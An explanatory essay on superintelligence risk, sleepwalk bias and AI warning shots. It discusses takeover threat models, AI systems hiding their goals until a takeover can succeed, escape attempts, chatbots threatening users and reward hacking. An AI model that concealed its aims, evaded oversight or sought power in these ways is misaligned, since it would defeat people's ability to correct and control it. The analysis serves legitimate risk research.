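# Whether conditions at the time of superintelligence development could make its risks avoidable

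## The claim that superintelligence would be fatal under present conditions

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds humans at almost every mental task. Nobody has built it, though some AI companies openly plan to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea in a 2014 book, and his definition includes persuasion and manipulation as well as science and planning. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, stress this breadth because it affects whether people could simply switch such a system off.

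Alignment means giving an AI system goals that make it act as its developers or humanity intend. Developers do this imperfectly with today's systems. Some writers conclude that a superintelligence would pursue its own goals and that everyone would die. A common reply is that conditions will have changed by the time anyone can build one. Accidents may have alarmed people, governments may have acted, and safety methods may have improved.

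Such changes help only if they come before the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent catastrophe, and that point could pass unnoticed. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that it could come years before any AI system holds political power. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a developer has confined a superhuman system but cannot align it, rivals will soon have their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. In another, much weaker systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. AI that is very good at persuasion might also be enough, if it makes public debate so tribal that no government takes the risk seriously. Kokotajlo also allows that influence over the future may decline gradually over several years, in which case there is no single date.

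### The thesis and the argument for it

The best-known statement of the pessimistic view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", every person on Earth will die, and they mean this literally. They think somebody will eventually build such a system unless the world prevents it, but they say little about when.

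*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, starts its argument from the way engineers make AI systems, which it describes as "grown, not crafted". Jakub Kraus explains what this means for a language model in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review for the legal and security publication Lawfare. Engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, then run fairly simple algorithms that adjust the numbers over months while processing trillions of words. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves, but nobody can tell from looking at them what that behaviour will be. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its conduct.

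Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed at things will lead it to want things, though perhaps not what its developers intended. They use "want" in the thin sense in which a chess engine wants to win: it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but produced a species that craves ice cream and Doritos. Scott Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, retells their example of Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest case, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and forces them to chat with it. If it happens to prefer synthetic partners, it kills everyone and talks to those instead. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many complications like this, most of them impossible to guess beforehand, and they expect the system to conceal its preferences for as long as its developers have power over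 it.

They are equally sure that the superintelligence would win the ensuing conflict. Switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire, a program can copy itself in minutes, and a superintelligence could use technologies that no human has yet thought of. Three chapters tell the story of a takeover by an AI called Sable. The online *Resources for Part II* states that the story "isn't a prediction".

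They argue that these problems are so hard to fix because engineers ordinarily learn from failure, but nobody would survive to correct an alignment method that failed on the first superintelligence. They compare alignment with three unforgiving fields. A fault in a space probe may appear only after launch. A nuclear reaction can run away faster than its operators can respond. In computer security, an intelligent adversary looks for the one case the defenders forgot, and in alignment that adversary could be the system they are trying to secure.

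Much of this argument rests on analogy, and Kraus objects that the analogies do not all support the same conclusion. Evolution had no engineer who could pause it to check its progress, run clever tests and change course, whereas AI developers can do all of these. The objection weakens the case for near-certainty, but it does not show that the tests would catch a system that was hiding something.

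### How much the qualifying clause covers

Readers interpret the clause about techniques and understanding differently, which affects what they count as disagreeing with the thesis. Raemon (2025), in *The title is reasonable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reads it narrowly. Someone might expect interpretability, the research that tries to explain what happens inside a model, to advance so much that developers can predict fairly well how their next system will behave. On Raemon's reading, that person does not disagree with the thesis, because the conditions in the clause would no longer hold. The same is true of someone who expects developers to abandon "grown" systems for another kind. Raemon also separates the thesis from the policy based on it, which is to shut down the whole effort. A reader can accept that a superintelligence built today would kill everyone but reject the shutdown because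 they expect understanding to improve a good deal.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Raemon's post that this makes the thesis too easy to defend. Greenblatt expects that by the time anyone can build superintelligence, less capable AI systems will have done enormous amounts of research for developers, and that this research may well have replaced today's methods altogether. Read strictly, a claim about "current techniques" leaves out this likely path of AI development, although the warning is plainly meant to cover it. Greenblatt called this a motte and bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Greenblatt did not say that the new methods would be safer, and another commenter asked why it would be reassuring to replace lethal techniques with ones that might be worse.

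Raemon conceded that it is fair to dispute how different techniques and understanding would have to be for the clause to stop applying, but replied that interpretability progress at its present pace would clearly not be enough. The ambiguity has persisted since the book's launch. The 2026 essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls it extremely reckless to build AI more intelligent than all humans "given anything like our current technical understanding", without specifying how much better the understanding must get.

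### Kraus's objection

Kraus thinks the case for doom depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Changed conditions are relevant to the third question. Kraus writes that the book "sometimes assumes that society will sleepwalk into superintelligence", and gives as an example the Sable story, in which almost nobody tests, regulates or suspects the AI.

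People could instead notice many AI-related developments before superintelligence arrives. Kraus lists job losses, chatbot companions, autonomous weapons, deepfake scams, data centre construction and bioterrorism incidents. Public alarm could lead to new rules, up to the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want. Researchers could also use each generation of AI to make the next one safer, if lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

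The charge of sleepwalking fits the Sable story better than it fits the book's online supplement. *Will there be warning shots?* allows that a minor disaster, a frightening new algorithm or the book itself might turn the public against AI. It expresses doubt that much good would come of this, and one of its headings reads "Humanity isn't great at responding to shocks." Kraus replies that so sweeping a statement would need its own book to assess. Even an entirely convincing technical argument would not settle this dispute, which is about how governments, companies and voters would react.

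Kraus does not predict that people will respond well, and warns sceptics that it is far too early to declare victory.

### Could, probably will, and only if

Calling the risk avoidable can mean that people could avoid the disaster, that they probably will, or that they will only if they act now. Writers conflate these claims, but evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the default outcome of superintelligence is lethal, but that nobody has made one and its creation "can yet be prevented". The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is no pessimist about AI, agrees that people could prevent the disaster. His advice on a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues turn Pinker's remark and others like it into an explicit argument. In this argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after the world had passed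 several checkpoints, such as building the system, giving up control of the resources it runs on, and automating the whole economy. People can intervene at every checkpoint, so they can prevent the disaster.

That conclusion is about what people are able to do, which is not enough to forecast what they will do. Swoboda and colleagues give little weight to checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, since it could find its own resources, copy itself to many places and prepare for attempts to shut it down. They see more promise in the checkpoint before anyone builds one, but using it requires people to recognise that they are about to create something dangerous, and then to cooperate so that nobody goes ahead. Either step could fail. New abilities have appeared in AI models unexpectedly, tools for looking inside them can give plausible but misleading answers, and competing companies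 have reason to play down the danger. These problems are good reasons to doubt that people will probably avoid the disaster, but they are not enough to show that people will probably fail to avoid it.

The claim that people must act now depends on where the point of no return lies. The supplement argues that a warning will help only if the world has already prepared for it. Alexander describes a more moderate camp, which wants to prepare now through transparency and research, then decide on larger steps once truly dangerous systems are close and easier to understand. MIRI does not expect enough warning for that. Both camps want some action now, but they disagree about how much can wait. Someone who accepts the "only if people act now" claim can still be quite hopeful if they expect people to act.

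People could avoid the disaster either by not building a superintelligence or by building one safely. A treaty that monitors the world's advanced AI chips would help with the first approach but would not directly make a superintelligence safer. Better alignment methods would help with safety, but they might also make companies more eager to proceed. The two approaches can conflict, because using AI systems to solve alignment requires developers to keep making those systems more capable, which a halt would prevent. They can also be combined. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a ban lasting decades and, as Alexander reports, tentatively suggest using that time to enhance human intelligence and have the enhanced people work on safety.

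### The same risk under present conditions, different totals

A standard rule of probability shows how these pieces fit together:

P(extinction) = Σ P(C) × P(extinction | C)

C stands for one possible set of conditions when superintelligence is developed, or for the case in which nobody builds it during the period the estimate covers. P(C) is the chance of C, and P(extinction | C) is the chance of extinction if C holds. Σ adds up the product of these two numbers for every C. The cases must not overlap and must together cover every possibility.

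Suppose there is a 60% chance that conditions change before superintelligence is developed, and that the risk of extinction is 20% if they do and 90% if they do not. The overall risk is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 48%. These figures are invented, but they show how far the thesis is from an overall forecast. The thesis concerns the 90% risk if conditions stay the same, while Kraus's objection concerns the 60% chance that they change and the 20% risk if they do.

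Two people could agree that the risk under present conditions is 90%, and agree about every technical argument concerning a superintelligence built today, yet differ by almost seventy points on the overall risk. If one sees a 10% chance that conditions will change and thinks the risk would then be 60%, their overall estimate is 87%. If the other sees a 90% chance of change and thinks the risk would then be 10%, their overall estimate is 18%.

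Optimists, too, need to show more than that conditions will probably change. With a 90% risk under present conditions, the overall risk is below 10% only if the chance of change exceeds about 89%, even assuming the change removes the danger completely.

"Conditions change" is also a crude category. The 20% in the first example could be the average of two equally likely outcomes, one in which nobody builds the system and there is no risk, and one in which somebody builds it with better methods at a risk of 40%. These outcomes call for different evidence. Conditions can also get worse. If 15 of the 60 percentage points assigned to changed conditions belong to worlds where, say, a fiercer race between developers raises the risk to 95%, and the other figures stay the same, the total risk rises from 48% to about 59%.

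Published estimates are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and conditions. Raemon gives about a 60% chance that everyone dies if someone builds a superintelligence, and about 80% for an outcome that is catastrophic beyond recovery, a broader category than extinction. Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe from AI below 25%, and guesses that MIRI's figure for AI wiping out humanity is around 95 to 99%, while noting that the organisation is cagey about it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who commented on Raemon's post, took the authors to be defending a risk above 98% if people build superintelligence "on the current trajectory", and thought a risk above 20% far easier to defend. Unlike present conditions, a trajectory includes whatever changes one expects along the way. If extinction were certain under present conditions and the risk were 20% under changed ones,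 a total risk of 98% would imply only a 2.5% chance that conditions change. Anyone who puts the risk that high must think that change is very unlikely or that it would hardly help.

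## Whether predictions of disaster ignore how people will respond

The philosopher Stefan Schubert made an earlier, more general version of Kraus's complaint about sleepwalking in his 2016 *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. He argued that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. This tendency, which he called sleepwalk bias, could lead people to overestimate existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

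### Schubert's argument

Schubert starts from failed forecasts. Karl Marx expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a bloody revolution, other writers predicted environmental disasters and resource shortages, and many people expected computers to fail at the start of 2000. Schubert thinks most or all of these dangers could have ended in catastrophe if people hadn't worked hard and inventively to prevent it.

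Schubert suggests two reasons why forecasters overlook this. Extending a present trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction in the strict sense is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. An engineer can truthfully warn that a dam will burst if nobody repairs it while being confident that somebody will. The warning would be too pessimistic as a prediction.

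Speakers may have a motive for blurring the line between a warning about what would happen without action and a flat prediction of disaster. Everybody knows people will take some action, so the warning is not very alarming. The flat prediction may prompt more action and so make the disaster less likely. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* uses this idea to explain why climate scientists tend to be more cautious in their papers than in the popular media. They worry that if their public forecasts allowed for future cuts in emissions, people would feel less need to make the cuts.

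Schubert concludes that sleepwalk bias is one reason to be somewhat less worried about existential risk. People who study such risks may share the bias, since it seems to be common, but they have thought about the subject a lot and may have overcome it or even overcorrected. A reader compared the argument to a "law" proposed by the cartoonist Scott Adams, that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert replied that Adams was forecasting how things will turn out, while sleepwalk bias is only one consideration among several, and the others might be strong enough to make people too optimistic overall.

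### Marx, scarce resources and Y2K

A failed forecast is evidence of sleepwalk bias only if the danger was real, people's efforts averted it, and the forecaster had not allowed for those efforts. Few of the examples clearly meet all three conditions.

Some governments tried to prevent the kind of revolution Marx forecast. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health, accident and old-age insurance, partly to draw workers away from socialism. But living standards in industrial countries also rose for reasons that had little to do with fear of revolution. And in Russia, the government had twelve years to respond after an uprising in 1905, but revolution still came in 1917.

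The best-known forecast of scarcity is Thomas Malthus's 1798 claim that population tends to outgrow the food supply. One of Schubert's readers pointed out that Malthus described only what would happen if population grew without limit, and did not think that it must, so he is a better example of a warning mistaken for a prediction than of a forecaster who ignored how people would respond. Forecasts that oil would run out did underestimate human ingenuity. But scarcity raises the price of oil, so companies could respond by finding more of it without giving up profits or trusting their rivals. A danger that comes from a profitable activity is harder to deal with because the response may require both.

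The computer problem, known as Y2K, is better documented. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Some people expected severe economic damage, and a few expected the end of civilisation. The United States spent about $100 billion on preparations, and one journalist put the worldwide figure at $500 billion. Very little went wrong on the day. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. Engineers had found serious faults. Martyn Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on Y2K, recalled in the Gulf Times that one would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. A tenth of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999.

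The economist John Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Eastern European countries almost entirely ignored the problem, yet none of these countries had serious failures. Quiggin also thought that evidence from 1999 should have changed the forecasts. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of all failures to occur that year, partly because many organisations' 2000 financial year began in 1999. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system, so he argued that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. Quiggin and a few other sceptics had said before 2000 that the danger was overstated.

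Defenders of the effort reply that countries that did little still benefited from other people's work. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* notes that software companies sent their corrections worldwide. The Senate committee was itself somewhat surprised by how little went wrong abroad. It thought forecasters had underestimated the repairs made in the last two months of 1999 and the influence of multinational companies in the countries where they operated, and that emergency plans had worked better than expected. These are the mistakes Schubert describes, and they are the best evidence for sleepwalk bias in the Y2K record.

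But forecasters also seem to have been wrong about the hazard itself. According to the same report, experts in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2 to 3% of the chips in machinery and other equipment to fail. Tests at the end of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%, two to three thousand times lower. This error is not evidence that forecasters underestimated how people would respond. Quiggin found that nobody had seriously evaluated the programme afterwards, so it is unclear how much of the excessive pessimism came from each mistake.

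Y2K was also unusually easy to respond to. Everybody knew the deadline, programmers knew how to correct the fault, and a company that repaired its own computers got most of the benefit itself.

### When people do sleepwalk

Schubert later listed circumstances in which people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster. It may arrive too fast for them to react. They may be unable to tell whether it is coming, as with the financial crisis of 2008. It may be visible but seem less urgent than other concerns, especially to voters, as with climate change. Conflict may prevent cooperation, as before the First World War, or each party may leave the work to the others, as also happens with climate change. Finally, the technical problem may be harder than people first thought.

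Schubert suggested that artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human mental abilities, might be a danger that is hard to observe, like the financial crisis. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nearly the whole list applies to superintelligence. They expect the system to hide its aims and act quickly, and they think alignment is much harder than developers suppose. Rivalry between companies and countries adds the problem of conflict. A critic who accuses them of sleepwalk bias therefore has to explain why people will prevent a disaster from superintelligence, as they did with Y2K, rather than fail to, as they did in 1914.

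Schubert guessed that most people do not distinguish enough between these situations, and expect a moderate amount of sleepwalking everywhere when there is a lot in some cases and almost none in others. If so, even a forecaster who is too pessimistic on average could be too optimistic about a particular danger. Schubert advised modeling the likely response to each existential risk separately.

### Forecasts that change the risk

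A self-defeating prediction becomes false because people respond to it. Most forecasts do not have this problem. Predicting when the Sun will swallow the Earth, for example, has no effect on the Sun. Forecasts of disaster often do have it, because governments use them to decide what precautions to take. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such responses made accurate economic forecasting generally impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon proved, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, that a forecaster can in many cases allow for the response by finding a figure that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

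Suppose that an official body announces a risk *a*, and that the actual risk then becomes

actual risk = 0.6 − 0.5*a*

If the announced risk is zero, nobody takes precautions and the actual risk is 60%. Announcing a higher risk leads people to take precautions, which lower the actual risk by half the announced figure. A forecaster who ignores this response will announce 60%, and the risk will fall to 30%. If the forecaster then announces 30%, people take fewer precautions and the risk rises to 45%. Announcing 45% brings it to 37.5%. Each correction is half the size of the one before, and the forecasts converge on 40%. This is the only forecast that is still correct after people respond to it, because *a* = 0.4 is the only solution to *a* = 0.6 − 0.5*a*, where *a* is both the announced and the actual risk.

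If the actual risk changes smoothly with the announced risk, at least one forecast must stay correct after people respond to it. The actual risk cannot be below an announcement of 0% or above an announcement of 100%, so the two must be equal at some value from 0% to 100%. Grunberg (1986) therefore says in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative.

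The exceptions involve sudden jumps. Suppose a government does nothing while the announced risk is below 20%, which leaves the actual risk at 50%, but takes strong measures once the announcement reaches 20%, which cuts the risk to 5%. Any announcement below 20% is then too low, and any announcement of 20% or more is too high, so no announcement can be right.

Perdomo proves that forecasters can get around even this difficulty, in a limited sense, by choosing their announcements at random. In this example, they could announce a figure just below 20% a third of the time and exactly 20% the rest of the time. The average risk would be 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 5% = 20%, which matches the average announcement. But each announcement would still be wrong, by about 30 percentage points for the lower figure and 15 for the higher one. The method is therefore much more useful for making many similar forecasts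 than for forecasting an event that may happen only once.

An accurate forecast may not be the most useful one either. In the second case, announcing 20% is inaccurate but cuts the risk to 5%. In the first case, announcing that disaster is certain cuts the risk to 10%, the lowest possible level. Perdomo similarly argues that a forecast can match what happens and still be undesirable because another forecast would have led to a better outcome. In the equations, people believe whatever the forecaster announces, but a forecaster who repeatedly exaggerates may lose that trust.

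These examples make failed predictions harder to interpret. If a forecast of a 60% risk prompts a response that lowers the risk to 30%, the forecaster may have ignored the possibility of a response, or may have expected one and chosen the figure to produce it. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends avoiding this ambiguity by giving separate forecasts for different responses.

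### Memory and survival

Schubert's evidence is a set of examples that came to mind, and other people think of different ones. One reader replied with the First World War, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, the sinking of the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis. One could add the COVID-19 pandemic, which came after years of warnings. Schubert asked whether the reader meant only that people had sleepwalked in these cases, or that forecasters had wrongly expected them to act. The question is fair because a disaster is evidence against sleepwalk bias only if someone had predicted that people would prevent it. The same standard applies to Schubert's own examples, which are mostly events rather than recorded forecasts of how people would behave.

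Another reader suggested collecting a representative sample of predictions and warnings and checking how they turned out, but admitted that this would be hard. The closest check of this kind covers environmental and health risks. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in a European Environment Agency report, examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. It counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met this standard, including the American response to swine flu in 1976. About a third of the 88 involved real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain.

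In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Louis Anthony Cox objected that the original version of this study used criteria that label many highly uncertain risks as real. Even if the count is right, it does not test sleepwalk bias directly, because it measures whether dangers existed, not whether forecasters foresaw how people would respond. Most of the case studies in the agency's reports are about failures to act on early warnings, and they do show that such failures happen often. But the editors chose those cases for their lessons, so they are no more representative than Schubert's. The evidence could also be biased against Schubert, because people easily forget a disaster that was quietly prevented or mistake it for a false alarm.

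A further problem is that nobody can look back on human extinction, so every past prediction of it has failed, however great the danger was. If a hundred planets each faced one disaster with a 50% chance of killing everyone, about fifty would survive, and historians on all of those could truthfully write that their species had always survived. This does not affect Y2K itself, since people would have been around to remember a wave of computer failures, but it does affect conclusions about extinction drawn from such cases. The Cold War is somewhere in between. The world avoided nuclear war, but there were several close calls, and it is hard to say how much was due to caution and how much to luck.

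### When optimism defeats itself

Forecasters can also have too much faith in human effort. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that online prediction markets, where people bet on future events, overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. Achieving a personal goal is very different from preventing a global disaster, but the finding makes it doubtful that forecasters underrate human effort in general. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* discusses several biases that could make AI researchers underestimate the danger, such as optimism about their own exposure to harm and an exaggerated sense of control. These biases had held up when psychologists repeated the experiments, whereas Schubert offers no experiment that demonstrates sleepwalk bias.

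Optimism can also reduce the effort it relies on. If everyone expects somebody else to deal with a danger, perhaps nobody will. The first worked case includes this effect, so an announced risk of 10% leads to an actual risk of 55%. Schubert wrote that "if pessimistic predictions may be self-defeating, so may optimistic predictions", and warned against using sleepwalk bias as a reason to work less on existential risk.

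There is little direct evidence of how strong this effect is. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, suggests that confident forecasts may have made supporters of the expected winner complacent in the British vote to leave the European Union and the 2016 American presidential election, but it does not treat these cases as proof. The same forecast can make some people complacent, lead others to join the likely winner and spur opponents to work harder. Observers often cannot separate these effects even afterwards, and cannot know in advance which will dominate.

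Pessimistic forecasts could raise the risk as well as lower it. A company that thinks its rivals will build superintelligence whatever happens may decide to build it first. Suppose the actual risk is 0.2 + 0.5*a*, where *a* is the announced risk. The consistent forecast is again 40%, but announcing 60% now raises the risk to 50%, whereas in the first case it lowered the risk to 30%. A forecaster who knows only that people will respond therefore can't tell which way to adjust an estimate.

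### How large a correction

Sleepwalk bias is a reason to lower an overall forecast of disaster that assumes nobody will respond, though it doesn't affect the thesis about present techniques. If the forecast is 90% and an effective response would remove the danger entirely, a 10% chance of such a response lowers the forecast to 81%, and a 70% chance lowers it to 27%. Schubert's examples justify some reduction, but they don't show how large it should be.

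A forecast needs less correction for sleepwalk bias if the forecaster has already considered how people will respond. MIRI's supplement discusses public alarm and argues that it would probably achieve little. To lower MIRI's estimate, a critic would have to show that this argument is wrong, because simply adjusting the estimate for sleepwalk bias could count the same response twice.

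## What a warning shot is and whether one would come in time

People who expect a response to the danger of superintelligence usually expect something to prompt it. Writers on AI risk call this a warning shot, meaning an AI-related event, short of an existential catastrophe, that could lead people to act against a larger danger. It also has to come in time for people to respond.

### What counts as a warning shot

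Definitions of a warning shot differ in how much harm they require. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Warning shot* reserves the term for a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. It calls any event that raises concern a "warning sign", and gives an exceptionally persuasive book as a possible example. A "fire alarm" is a warning sign that makes the danger common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows about it and knows that everybody else does too.

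In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses "warning shots" for attempts to gain power that people notice and correct in fairly weak systems, such as breaking out of a contained environment or getting unauthorised access to resources. An attempt counts even if it causes no harm, and researchers might provoke one deliberately in a setting they are confident they can control.

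Other definitions depend on how people react. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked for events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who were then sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. One respondent called this a high bar, since even COVID-19 would probably fail it as a warning about existential risk from pandemics. A still stricter definition requires more than half of policymakers to want to stop AI development.

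Two people debating *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, found that they disagreed about the likelihood of warning shots largely because they defined the term differently. One had assumed that a warning shot must kill someone or cost millions of dollars, because it had to alarm people whom ordinary evidence had not moved. The other counted anything that could create agreement among experts, even a fault that developers caught in training. Under that definition, an AI that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game without finishing the race was a minor warning shot.

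Under the broadest definitions, warning shots have already happened, but we can infer little from this about whether anyone will act. The strictest definitions count only events after which most policymakers want to act, and it is uncertain whether one will ever occur. Showing that warnings are likely under a broad definition and that they work under a strict one does not show that an effective warning is likely. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists "What things might serve as warning shots?" as an open question.

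### Gwern's point

The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern's main example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Many people found the threats funny because Sydney could not carry them out. They shared memes about Sydney and set its words to music, while Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. Gwern writes that someone who waits for a warning shot before worrying is really saying that they will be convinced by an event that convinces them.

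Near misses are ambiguous in the same way. The close calls of the Cold War alarm some people and reassure others, since none ended in nuclear war. Gwern connects this with the "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to small faults because nothing bad follows at once. After a plane crash or factory explosion, investigators find many earlier faults that look like obvious warnings in hindsight.

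A standard rule of probability shows how two reasonable people can disagree about the same event:

new odds of danger = old odds × P(event | danger) / P(event | no danger)

Suppose two people each put the chance of danger at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then read the same threatening chatbot transcript. The transcript is a warning only to the first person, who thinks it is four times as likely if the danger is real. That makes the odds 1 to 1 and raises the first person's estimate to 50%. The second person thinks a chatbot trained on human writing would produce threats either way, so their estimate stays at 20%.

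Gwern's conclusion that there will be no warning shots goes further than the argument supports. An event can need interpretation and still convince many people. The circularity also disappears if a sceptic specifies beforehand what observation would change their mind. But Gwern's point does show that a forecast of warning shots must both predict dramatic events and explain why people who are not yet worried would see them as evidence of a larger danger.

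### The argument from failed attempts

The main reason to expect warnings is that flawed systems will probably attempt harmful things before any system can succeed at them. Carlsmith notes that weaker systems are easier to correct and worse at anticipating when people will correct them. He quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and would then presumably stop building systems that kept failing in the same alarming way.

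Replies to Kokotajlo describe several ways a dangerous system might defeat itself. It might not understand that it runs on a physical machine, and so destroy the data centre it depends on. A system that cared only about the next hour would have no reason to wait for a better opportunity. Even a patient system might gamble if its developers were about to replace it with one with different goals.

The argument becomes stronger as developers build more systems. If each system has a probability *p* of making a premature and visible attempt, and *n* systems decide independently, then

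P(at least one visible attempt) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, the chance of at least one attempt is about 18% for ten systems and 87% for a hundred. A single reckless system would be enough to reveal the problem, even if most of the others were patient and competent.

However, the systems may not act independently. Hubinger expects that training the first advanced systems will cost far more than running them, so most organisations will use copies of an existing system and most competitors will imitate its methods. The systems would then have similar goals and could coordinate, so either all of them would turn on people at once or none would. If a hundred copies always made the same choice, the chance of a premature attempt would be 2%, the same as for one system. With five independent groups of identical systems, it would be about 10%.

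A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that companies adapt the same model to different tasks, which could give the resulting systems different goals. The commenter also pointed out that humans are very similar and often fail to coordinate. The number of chances for a warning therefore depends on how differently AI products behave, and the number of products in use is a poor guide to it.

A warning shot also requires a period in which systems are capable enough to frighten people but not capable enough to win. Kokotajlo thought this range of ability was very narrow. The example in the question was a system about as clever as a very clever politician, which escapes and takes over North Korea before anyone stops it. Kokotajlo considered such scenarios implausible because a system that could get that far would probably be too capable to fail. One respondent accepted that the range might be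 narrow for seizing a country, but not for killing many people or badly frightening them.

How long systems stay within this range depends on the pace of progress. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee enough time, since AI ability could grow in small steps in very quick succession. Carlsmith warns that a short interval would leave little time for the evidence to affect research and policy, though people can make some decisions quickly, such as recalling a product.

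### Hiding until success is possible

A system that wants power and understands its situation has good reason to behave well until it can take over. Whether a failed attempt comes first depends on the order in which three abilities develop, which a commenter on Hubinger's post distinguished: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. If deception and judgement develop first, the first takeover attempt will probably succeed, even if all three abilities grow gradually.

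Carlsmith gives a reason why this order is possible. To see why power would be useful, a system must understand how its actions affect the world, and much the same understanding would let it see the consequences of being caught. The period of open misbehaviour could therefore be very short or not occur at all. Kokotajlo likewise expected that most systems that were almost able to win would wait for a better chance. He gave about a 5% chance that one would try despite poor odds, get part of the way and fail.

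This reasoning applies best to attempts to take over the world, but warnings could also come from smaller crimes. Another commenter imagined an AI that tricks a chief executive into handing over all of a company's money. Somebody objected that the company would then shut the AI down, so the AI would have reason to avoid this too. The reply was that the same logic would prove that people never deceive each other. That is a fair answer for systems with modest or short-term goals, but it is weaker for a system that expects to control everything if it waits, because that system would give up more by acting early than most human swindlers do.

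One respondent to Kokotajlo expected AI employees to embezzle money, AI assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert. The respondent saw only a 10 to 20% chance that all systems would want to take over the world, and so expected plenty of visible failures by systems with lesser aims. But the respondent thought that developers would gradually eliminate these failures, leaving only the patient and treacherous systems. Whether the earlier incidents served as a warning would then depend on how far people were willing to generalise from them.

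This makes it hard to interpret a fall in the number of incidents. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to be honest, or only to avoid lies that developers can detect. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to produce fewer warnings whether or not alignment has improved, because they will be better at predicting what people will notice. Observers could wrongly conclude that the earlier problems came from a lack of intelligence and that progress had solved them. Better detection could counteract this effect, so warnings will not necessarily stop altogether. But a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety unless there is an independent way to tell whether a system is hiding something.

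### Weak failures and the Lemoine effect

The failures of weak systems may also look trivial. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence need not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as a primate a tenth of the way to becoming human does not travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon. If the ability to defeat humanity appears only above some threshold, the damage weaker systems do gives little indication of how close that threshold is.

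The comparison does not show that the damage will be small, since a fairly weak system could kill many people if somebody put it in charge of dangerous equipment. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would blame the right thing for such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might argue that they needed to build better AI for pandemic defence.

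They also worry that early alarms make people less willing to listen to later ones. They call this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. According to *The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, and too early. Others correctly dismiss it because the technology is still weak, but they keep dismissing it as the technology improves because they have learned not to take that concern seriously.

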